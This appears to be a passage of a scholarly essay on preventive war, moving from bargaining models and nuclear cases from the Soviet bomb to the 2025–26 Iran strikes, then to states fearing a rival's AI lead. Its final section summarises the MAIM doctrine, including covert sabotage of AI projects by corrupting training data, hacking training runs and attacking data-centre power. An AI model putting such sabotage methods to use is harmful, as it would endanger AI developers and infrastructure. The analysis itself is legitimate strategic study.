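Even when hedging works, peaceful states suffer restrictions they have done nothing to deserve. Monteiro and Debs showed that economic restrictions can drive a weaker side to war, so anyone arguing for hedging has to weigh that danger against what the stronger side learns. But the threat of limited measures may help a weaker side that controls its own growth. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, find that the availability of such measures can prevent a larger war and help a rising side make credible assurances. This depends on what each side is unsure about, since better limited strikes led to war in Schram's earlier model.

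The stronger side can also learn about its rival by withdrawing from a region and watching what the rival does there (Yoder 2019, *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*). Britain reduced its presence in the Western Hemisphere around 1900, and its relations with the United States then improved. Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline* examines this case and three others, and finds that leaders were largely unaware that they could learn about a rival through withdrawal or limited opposition.

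### Binding oneself

Gestures that only reveal intentions cannot help when both sides already know that the weaker one will want more once it is strong enough to get it. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, compares several kinds of reassurance in a model of this problem. Spending resources only to show goodwill has no strategic value, because the weaker side will be just as tempted to demand more later. Limiting its own growth works, as in Chadefaux's model. Fuerst finds that public promises can also work if breaking them would be politically damaging.

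Yoder doubts that governments can often make such public promises. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but are less likely to object when a leader breaks a promise of restraint towards a rival they dislike. He cites experiments in which breaking an assurance harmed leaders politically less than backing down from a threat, or not at all.

Institutions can provide a firmer limit. Fuerst argues that West Germany reassured France between 1949 and 1955 because it feared preventive action. West Germany placed its coal and steel industries under a shared authority and later rearmed inside NATO and the Western European Union. In 1954 it also agreed not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. These commitments were easier to believe because allied troops were already stationed in the country. Joining an institution that does not limit a state's future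 strength is much less reassuring, since a hostile state may join for the benefits and later leave or change the rules.

### Inspections that show where to strike

If the weaker side agrees to stay weak, its rival needs to know that it is complying. Inspectors can usually find out, but they may also learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. A workable agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the other side would rather use the information to attack.

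We can combine their model with the earlier figures. The total value is 20 (δ = 0.95), war destroys a tenth of it, and the stronger side has a 0.9 chance of winning. In each period, the weaker side can spend 0.1 on secret arming. This has a one in five chance of success, and success would raise its chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.4. Without an agreement, the stronger side attacks, because war is worth 16.2 to it and tolerating the programme is worth at most 14.3.

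An agreement would save the 2 that war destroys, and the stronger side can use part of this saving to reward compliance. The reward deters cheating if the stronger side has at least a 36% chance per period of detecting a secret programme. If satellites and spies give it only a 20% chance, it also needs inspectors.

Suppose inspectors raise the chance of detection to 50%, but what they see also raises the stronger side's chance of winning to 93%. An attack is then worth 16.7 to the stronger side, so an agreement must give it at least that much. The weaker side must get about 2.8, or it will shut the inspectors out and start arming. These amounts add up to 19.5, which is less than the 20 available, so an agreement is possible. If inspections raised the stronger side's chance of winning to 97% instead, the two sides would need slightly more than 20 and no agreement could satisfy both.

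Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections reveal nothing of military use, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the stronger side would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. The secrecy that causes war in Debs and Monteiro's model therefore has to be explained, and one explanation is that inspections could reveal something of military use.

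Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspections of either would have revealed to the United States how to reach him while it was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Baliga and Sjöström offered a different explanation, that Saddam wanted his enemies to remain unsure whether he had weapons. Recordings of his meetings, in which officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime, support Coe and Vaynman. Their further claim that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war is less certain, because it assumes that the United States would have been satisfied with disarmament alone.

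The sides can avoid the trade-off if the stronger one can check compliance without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but failed to limit aircraft and armies. Satellites later made it possible to check limits on missiles in fixed silos. A limit of a hundred weapons is also easier to verify than a ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less.

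Inspections can be safe if they are narrow enough. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded partly because negotiators settled for narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The 2015 agreement with Iran similarly gave inspectors easier access to reactors and enrichment plants than to military bases.

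A neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying would remove the problem altogether if both sides trusted it to report violations and keep everything else secret. But the inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated, so a weaker side has good reason to doubt that any inspector can keep secrets from a much stronger rival.

### Guarantees from third parties

A third party can make the stronger side's promise more believable by threatening to fight if that side attacks. In the example at the start of this section, attacking a disarmed rival is worth 0.855 per period to the stronger side, and peace is worth 0.7. If the third party's intervention would reduce the value of attacking to 0.4, the stronger side will keep its promise as long as it thinks the chance of intervention is at least 34%.

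The guarantor's promise must also be believable, and greater power does not always make it so. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, finds that a third party's statements of support are informative only if it is powerful enough, but not too powerful. A promise of support may embolden the protected state and so make conflict more likely, a risk that an insincere third party would be reluctant to run. But if the third party is so powerful that its promise mainly deters the adversary, it can make the promise at little risk even if it is insincere. Trager concludes that a stronger third party can therefore increase the danger of war.

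Guarantees can also conflict with inspections. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain promised to defend France against a German attack. According to Coe and Vaynman, British ministers later resisted arms inspections partly because these would have shown France how little Britain had to fight with.

A guarantor also cannot easily leave the weaker side to defend itself. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) argues that when a great power tries to replace its own troops with a stronger local army, the adversary is tempted to attack before that army is ready. Allies that see this danger obstruct the change, which helps explain why American forces stayed in Europe in the early Cold War even though Washington wanted to reduce its role.

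If the guarantor is the stronger side, its guarantee adds nothing to its promise. Prussia was one of five powers that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and in 1914 the German Empire, which Prussia had formed and led, invaded Belgium. The guarantee still had some force only because Britain, another of the five, was strong enough to act on it. Britain went to war with Germany, but Belgium still spent four years under occupation.

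### Which promises fail first

All these devices depend on the promising side losing something if it breaks its promise. It might lose the chance of an easy gain, forfeit the rewards of an agreement, or lose a war against a guarantor. As one side becomes much stronger than the other, some of these losses shrink sooner than others.

The weaker side's gestures are likely to fail first, because a very weak side has little to give up now compared with what it might gain after growing. Kydd's model treats the sides alike, so it gives only a rough idea of the difficulty. If the present stakes are a ninth of the future ones, a gesture separates peaceful sides from hostile ones only when each side thinks the other has between a 5.0% and a 5.6% chance of being peaceful. Above that range, a hostile side would make the gesture too. Hedging has the same problem, because a side that can seize almost nothing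 today has no reason to reveal its aims.

Inspections become harder to arrange as war becomes less destructive. If Schub is right that wars against weak opponents destroy less, greater inequality means that avoiding war preserves less with which to reward compliance. The weaker side then needs closer watching, but there is less it can safely reveal.

| Share destroyed by war (d) | Chance of detection needed per period | Highest chance of winning that inspections can safely give the stronger side |
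|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 16% | no limit |
| 0.12 | 25% | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 36% | 0.96 |
| 0.08 | 53% | 0.93 |
| 0.06 | 82% | 0.91 |

*Results for the arms control example, in which the stronger side's chance of winning is 0.90 without inspections. The detection figures assume that inspections reveal nothing of military use.*

Limits that the stronger side can check from a distance should last longer, because they do not require the weaker side to expose itself. But they remove only the stronger side's fear that the weaker side will grow more powerful. The stronger side might still attack for gain, so the weaker side needs protection even after accepting the limits. A third party can protect it only while the stronger side has reason to fear that third party.

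## What states have done

Nuclear programmes are a good test of the theory because they promise a large shift in power but take years to finish, which gives the stronger side time to act. They also tend to leave written records, at least in the countries that considered attacking. Between 1945 and 1964, the Soviet Union and China, both weaker than the United States, built nuclear weapons. US leaders considered attacking each of them but decided against it. In 2003, however, the United States invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear programme.

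### The Soviet bomb, 1945–54

In 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and by far the richest, although the Soviet Union kept a larger army in Europe. American officials expected a Soviet bomb to cancel much of their advantage and expose American cities to surprise attack. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) quotes a note President Truman wrote to himself in June 1946, imagining dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin and eventually setting up "a free world". Truman did not attack the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949.

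Historians usually say the United States did not launch a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s because the likely losses were too great. The United States had sent most of its army home and could not have stopped Soviet troops from overrunning Western Europe. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Other historians stress moral objections. NSC 68, the policy paper that set out American strategy in April 1950, said that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable.

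Bas and Coe doubt that the likely toll of a war fully explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, because the United States was unprepared by choice. After the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War, it decided to rearm and greatly strengthened its forces in about two years. It could have done the same in 1946–48. They suggest that American leaders saw no hurry. In the late 1940s, intelligence analysts thought a Soviet test was most likely in 1953 and very unlikely before 1951.

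The earlier example, in which the weaker side's chance of winning rises by 0.4, shows why a distant threat may not be worth a war. If the rise is certain to come next period, the stronger side attacks. If the rise is uncertain, the stronger side gains about 0.145 by putting off the war for one period, because it meanwhile takes everything in dispute and avoids the destruction. The stronger side loses about 4.9 if its rival gets the weapon during that period, so it should wait as long as the chance of this is below about 3%. If the chance is 2% in each of four periods, waiting is the right choice every time, but the rival still has about an 8% chance of getting the weapon by the end. On Bas and Coe's account, 1949 was roughly such a case, in which waiting was the right choice and the rival got the weapon anyway.

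The weaker side can improve its chances of avoiding attack by hiding its nuclear progress. Bas and Coe point out that the United States knew the Soviet programme existed but not how far it had advanced, partly because it did not realise how much Soviet spies had learned. If the programme had been easy to watch, the best moment to attack would have been just before it succeeded. The Soviet Union also delayed its first test until it had material for more bombs, so that it would not reveal its new capability while it had nothing in reserve.

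This explanation fits the years before 1949 better than the years after. The Soviet arsenal was tiny in 1950 and certain to grow, and by 1952 the United States had the forces it had earlier lacked. In 1954 it still had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Some officers wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. Truman's Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace in August 1950, and the government disowned the speech. Eisenhower, who had worried in private about paying for deterrence indefinitely, approved a policy at the end of 1954 that rejected preventive war. By then American leaders could no longer assume that the shift in power was years away, so the harm they expected from war and their moral objections must have been their main reasons for not attacking.

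Soviet behaviour fits the theory's account of how a rising side uses new strength. Bas and Coe note that Moscow was careful not to provoke a war while the American nuclear monopoly lasted, but approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

### Wars over muskets and over a bomb nobody had yet

Bas and Coe's article presents a formal model with three historical illustrations, including the Soviet bomb, but no statistical sample. In the model, preventive war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. Leaders act on the shift they expect, so they may attack to prevent one that would never have happened, or ignore one that does happen.

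Bas and Coe's second example is the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began trading muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast, who used them to raid tribes further south that had none. The fighting lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe think the northern tribes attacked because they expected their advantage to be brief, since the ships would soon find other harbours. War was also easier for them because muskets let them fight from a distance and potatoes, another European import, fed long expeditions.

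It is hard to tell prevention from opportunity here, because a tribe that wanted captives, land or revenge would have attacked at the same moment. Revenge certainly mattered, since the northern leader Hongi Hika was avenging a defeat that his people, the Ngāpuhi, had suffered in about 1807. The case does show that a temporary monopoly on a weapon can make an attack attractive even when the victims are not yet growing stronger.

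The third illustration is the war of June 1967. A group of historians argues that Egypt wanted to stop Israel's nuclear programme, and that Israel saw Egyptian troop movements as preparation for an attack on its reactor at Dimona. Bas and Coe acknowledge that this claim is controversial, but in their model war can break out before either side has a new weapon if both can see that the weapon is coming, that it will matter a great deal and that one side is likely to get it first. They expect such wars to be rare because people seldom know what the next important weapon will be, and most new weapons change the balance of power only a little.

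### China, 1963–64

China was much weaker relative to the United States than the Soviet Union had been, and President Kennedy was more worried about a Chinese bomb than most of his officials. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American planners considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

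Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that neither was worth it. He expected China to use a small arsenal cautiously, because the United States could destroy China in reply. An attack might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and even a successful one would only buy time. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later.

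The advisers judged the shift to be small, and for a long time they were right. China did not have missiles that could reach most of the United States until the early 1980s, and by then it was working with the United States against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China. During border fighting in 1969, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites.

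Schub found that very unequal pairs of states are the most dangerous, since the stronger side can expect an easy war. In 1964, however, inequality also reduced the American motive to attack China. American officials thought the United States was so far ahead that it would lose little if China acquired a few bombs. China was also so large that a war would not have been easy even if it had no bombs.

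### North Korea, 1994 and since

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed the spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. American officials thought it held enough plutonium for five or six bombs. Secretary of Defense William Perry had a plan to destroy the site from the air and was confident it would work, but he worried about how North Korea would retaliate. North Korea had thousands of guns and rockets, many of them within range of Seoul, and military commanders told President Clinton that a full-scale war might cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days.

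North Korea was therefore able to retaliate before it had any nuclear weapons. It could not reach the United States, but it could devastate an American ally and kill the American troops stationed there. The planned attack would almost certainly have destroyed the reactor without disarming North Korea.

Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. The freeze was the kind of limit on growth that Chadefaux describes, and it held at Yongbyon for eight years. But North Korea was also working secretly on uranium enrichment, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. In late 2002 the United States confronted North Korea over enrichment, and the agreement collapsed.

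North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. By September 2017 it had tested five more, along with missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury" that summer and met its leader, Kim Jong Un, the next year. A law that North Korea passed in 2022 provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its command system, a way to keep the threat of retaliation credible even if the leader is killed. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

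Attacking in 1994 might have prevented all this, or it might have caused the war that Clinton's commanders described. His decision not to attack looks reasonable given the figures he had. The case also shows how the chance to attack can disappear. American leaders already thought the likely losses were too high, and each year of delay added to the threat of nuclear retaliation.

### Israel's attacks on two reactors

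When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, it had the stronger air force and already had nuclear weapons. Iraq had been at war with Iran since the previous September and was in no position to open a second front. The Israeli Prime Minister, Menachem Begin, also faced a deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. All eight aircraft that dropped bombs returned safely. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and the UN Security Council condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favour.

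It is less clear whether the attack made Israel safer. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons while French technicians and international inspectors were present. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building nuclear weapons without a firm plan. She also concludes that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much better funded programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Foreign intelligence services largely missed it. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme, which might well have succeeded if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

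Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007, and no such sequel followed. Syria had built the reactor in secret with North Korean help, and Israel discovered it only when it was nearly finished. Israel asked the United States to bomb it, but President Bush refused because American intelligence had little confidence that Syria had the other parts of a weapons programme. Israel then attacked on its own and did not publicly acknowledge it for more than ten years, partly so that President Assad would not feel forced to respond. Assad denied that there had been a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried again, and civil war broke out there in 2011.

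Both attacks required little force and carried little risk for the same reasons. The target was a single above-ground building with a reactor that was not running, and its owner had good reason not to start a war. Iraq started again, with scientists, oil money and several years to work in, whereas Syria had relied on a foreign supplier and could not easily replace what it had lost. Destroying a building delays a programme, but it leaves the owner's motive in place and may strengthen it.

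### Iraq, 2003

The difference in power was greater still when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Bush administration feared that an Iraqi arsenal of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would shift the balance of power, and it expected the war to be cheap. Its budget director put the likely cost at $50–60 billion. Congress eventually provided more than $800 billion, and about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died. American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

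Debs and Monteiro treat the invasion of Iraq as the kind of mistaken war that their model of secret arming predicts. The United States could not tell whether Iraq had a weapons programme, Iraq could not prove that it had none, and American leaders thought that the losses from a war would be tolerable and that it would remove the danger for good.

The political scientist David Lake replied on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. He thought the model was a useful addition to bargaining theory and agreed with much of the history, including the explanation of why the United States treated Iraq and North Korea differently. But he raised three objections.

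Lake's first point is that Saddam did not try to prove he had no weapons programme, though this would have been hard to prove. Saddam deliberately obscured what he was doing throughout the 1990s, and Lake believes he wanted to keep Iran and potential Iraqi rebels uncertain. Debs and Monteiro's model has only two sides and can produce a war without this motive. Lake grants that, but thinks a model without it leaves out a central part of how the bargaining failed.

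Lake also questions whether there was any uncertainty, since everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons. They were wrong, but they acted as if they had full information, which made war almost certain unless Saddam gave in. Neither the false belief nor his failure to give in follows from bargaining theory. One reader of the post recalled that Saddam did largely cooperate with inspectors in the last weeks, and the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, said much the same at the time. That cooperation makes Saddam's conduct less puzzling, but the administration's confidence becomes harder to explain. In the model, a stronger side that searches and finds nothing becomes less sure that its rival is arming, yet the administration's confidence did not fall in early 2003, when the inspectors were finding nothing.

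Lake's last objection is that the administration badly misjudged the two quantities the model depends on, the cost of the war and its effectiveness. It defined success as removing Saddam and gave little thought to governing Iraq afterwards. Lake suspects this was deliberate, because a realistic estimate would have reduced public support for the war. The earlier example, in which arming has an effect of 0.36, shows how much such an error can matter. A leader who expects war to cost 0.05 will attack if he thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 14%. If the true cost is 0.30, he should attack only if he thinks that chance is above 83%.

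In the comments on the Duck of Minerva post, a scholar of presidential decisions suggested that the estimate was low because Bush disliked nation-building and thought that removing the regime's leaders would be enough, so he did not count the cost of rebuilding. A president who thought Iraq's institutions were the problem would have counted that cost and might have stayed out. If so, the same balance of power and the same intelligence could have led to war under one president and peace under another. The model shows how such a war can happen, but Lake's objections to it as an explanation of the Iraq war are persuasive.

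### Iran since June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. Enriched further, this would be enough for up to ten weapons, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The 2015 agreement had limited enrichment to 3.67%, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. American intelligence chiefs said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, but the fear was how quickly it could build one if it decided to.

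Attacking Iran had meanwhile become less risky. In 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group whose rockets were one of Iran's main means of retaliation, and damaged Iran's air defences. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, an Iranian ally, was overthrown that December. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. Iran responded to the American strikes by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar after giving advance warning, and nobody was killed.

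The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and ended inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear sites. The agency had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran suspended cooperation in July and agreed in September to a procedure for resuming inspections. It ended that agreement in November after the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticizing it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

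The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump has said the purpose was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The attackers have suffered far greater losses this time. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reports that an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, during what an Army report calls the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. Iran then used its position on the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

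The worst of the fighting ended in April, and in June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Within about a week they disagreed about what it meant. ABC 10 News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said they could come only after a final deal. No final deal followed. By the start of December, an American blockade had turned back 163 ships, attacks on tankers in the strait were continuing, and oil cost over 30% more than before the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iran insisted on seven conditions for reopening the strait. Trump said he no longer needed an agreement and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

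The attacks have worked so far, judging by what inspectors and satellites can see. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire* (2026). But the IAEA can no longer say where the enriched uranium is or what state it is in. It has also never inspected another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

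The attackers have therefore reduced both what Iran can do and what they know about it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, knowing less makes a mistaken attack more likely. Since February, Iran may have decided to build a weapon or given up the idea, and the two would look much alike from outside.

The quarrel over inspections resembles the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that the request for access was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, La Nouvelle Tribune reported. The United States had also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the reward might turn inspectors into spies, and Grossi promised to protect what they learned, according to The Business Times. Iran may be using these fears as an excuse, but they are reasonable for a country whose enemies openly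 discuss the next attack.

The blockade tests Monteiro and Debs's warning that economic pressure can give a weaker side a reason to fight. Trump presents it as an easier substitute for more bombing, but Ya Libnan reports that Iranian officials have said nobody in the region will export oil if Iran cannot.

### Libya and the conclusions weak states have drawn

In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, as the United States wanted Iraq, Iran and North Korea to do. He had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but was still far from a weapon. The United States could have attacked him with few losses and had just overthrown Saddam. Gaddafi had also been trying for years to end the sanctions on his country, so fear of attack was probably only one of his reasons.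 The United States took the equipment away and, in 2006, restored full diplomatic relations.

In 2011 Libyans rebelled against Gaddafi. When his forces advanced on the city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. The NATO air campaign that followed helped the rebels to overthrow him, and they killed him in October. No government had planned this in 2003, but the restraint that Gaddafi thought he had secured then lasted less than eight years.

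Other governments said publicly that Libya had made itself vulnerable by disarming. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to leave the country defenceless before invading it. In the same week Khamenei contrasted Gaddafi, who had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West, with Iran, which had refused to give way. After North Korea's nuclear test of January 2016, its news agency cited Saddam and Gaddafi as rulers destroyed after giving up their programmes. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2017 that the unfortunate lesson of Libya was that states should keep nuclear weapons if they have them and get them if they don't.

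Ukraine is a second example. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, though it had never fully controlled them, and received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. In 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry called the agreement a monument to short-sightedness.

Public statements like these are weak evidence of what causes a government to arm. North Korea had tested two bombs before the Libyan war began, so it could only cite Libya to justify a choice it had already made. Iran watched the same war and still accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in 2015. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990 and nobody has attacked it, though it had no powerful enemy to fear. The statements do show that other governments notice how a stronger state treats a country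 that has disarmed. North Korea is now harder to convince with an American promise of restraint because of what happened in Libya, and Iran is harder to convince because the United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018.

### What larger samples can and cannot show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically how those pairs of states differed from others. A state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had fought the target before, if the two states' foreign policies were far apart, and if the target was highly autocratic. States that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences.

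The later attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran fit this pattern well. The pattern also fills a gap in the bargaining models, in which any rival's growth is equally alarming. The United States never thought of bombing British or French reactors, because it had few disputes with either country that a bomb could help them win. But Fuhrmann and Kreps count plans that leaders rejected together with attacks they carried out, so their main result is more about which programmes frighten a stronger side than about when fear leads to war. For example, China in 1964 and Iraq in 1981 both met the conditions, but only Iraq was bombed.

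All such studies can only examine programmes that governments started. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that this is a problem if Debs and Monteiro are right, because a weaker side will not start building weapons if it expects its rival to notice and attack in time. Where the threat of preventive attack works best, there is therefore no programme or attack to study, and usually no document recording that anyone was afraid.

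A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose 100 states with a much stronger rival want a nuclear weapon, and so do 100 states with a rival of similar strength.

| | Much stronger rival | Rival of similar strength |
|---|---|---|
| States that start a programme | 10 | 50 |
| States that suffer an attack | 4 | 5 |
| Attacks as a share of programmes | 40% | 10% |
| Attacks as a share of all states that want the weapon | 4% | 5% |

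A researcher who studies only states that started programmes will find that a much stronger rival makes attack four times as likely. Among all the states that wanted the weapon, a much stronger rival makes attack slightly less likely, because most of the states in danger never started a programme. Schub recognized that this kind of selection could also distort his data on nuclear programmes.

The historical record also likely overstates how often leaders who think about attacking go through with it, because some of the plans that governments considered and dropped are probably still secret. Historians know about the American debates of 1949 and 1964 because the United States later released the papers. Hardly anything comparable is available for China or for most of the Soviet Union's decisions, and Israel acknowledged its attack on Syria only in 2018.

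These problems are smaller in individual cases, because historians can examine what leaders expected at the time. In most of the cases here, whether a state attacked or waited was more closely related to the expected cost of war than to the size of the shift in power it feared. A North Korean bomb was at least as alarming as an Iraqi one, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. The estimates were poor, though. American leaders thought they had until about 1953 to deal with a Soviet bomb, and fifty years later their successors expected a war in Iraq to cost less than a tenth of what it did.

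## States that fear a rival's decisive lead in AI

In the nuclear cases, the stronger side feared that a weaker one would catch up. Some writers on artificial intelligence think instead that a country behind in AI could attack the leader while it still has the chance, for fear that the leader will pull too far ahead. The attacker would expect to become weaker, and might already be the weaker side.

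These states are concerned about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The first state to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals.

### Why a lead could invite attack

Powell's condition for preventive war depends on how much one side's chance of winning is about to rise, regardless of which side is ahead now. Suppose the leader in AI would win a war today with probability 0.6, and superintelligence would make its victory certain. For a very patient rival, fighting now is worth 0.4(1 − d) per period, where d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. After the shift, the rival can keep at most d, the amount the leader saves by not fighting. The rival therefore attacks if war would destroy less than about 29% of the stakes.

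A raid on a few data centres, the buildings full of computer chips where developers train and run AI, would probably destroy far less than a nuclear war, so it is the more tempting option.

The power shift these states fear is extreme. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for AI to produce it. Military capability would have to advance very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by enabling a state to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

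Nobody knows whether AI can give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear, because the leader would need several demanding technologies to work at once. But they point out that a rival acts on what it fears, so fear of such an advantage could lead to war even if the advantage is impossible. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

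### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it succeed. The paper calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A rival has reason to act because the leader may use superintelligence to dominate everyone else if it can control it, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. The rival would begin with espionage to find out what to target. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data or the model, and use hackers to secretly disrupt the training so that the finished system performed badly.

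If covert sabotage failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. Missile strikes would come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt they would be needed. As a last resort, the rival could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

A state that expects rivals to sabotage its project has less reason to try for superintelligence alone, and the more reliable the sabotage, the less reason it has. Let V be the value of success to the leader, K the cost of the project and s the chance that sabotage stops it. The project's expected value is (1 − s)V − K, so the threat deters the leader only if s is above 1 − K/V. If success is worth 100 and the project costs 5, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time. If the leader would also lose 50 when its project was stopped, because its rival attacked other targets as well, the threshold would fall to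 about 63%.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. If each attempt at the project has a 5% chance of surviving sabotage, a leader that can make ten attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What it deters | A first strike | A bid for superintelligence |
| When it happens | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
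| How it deters | By punishing the attacker | Mainly by making the bid fail |
| Reason to go through with it | Weak once the victim has lost its cities | Strong while the project is unfinished |
| Evidence that the moment has come | Usually unmistakable | Open to dispute |
| Result of waiting too long | Surviving weapons still work | The leader may be out of reach |

The threat of sabotage is easier to believe than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a country that stops a dangerous project may save itself. But a country with missile submarines can wait until it is sure that it has been attacked, whereas a country that relies on sabotage has to act before the harm occurs and on uncertain evidence. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore relies on the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace, which makes it closer to Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor than to a submarine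 patrol.

### Criticisms of MAIM and the replies

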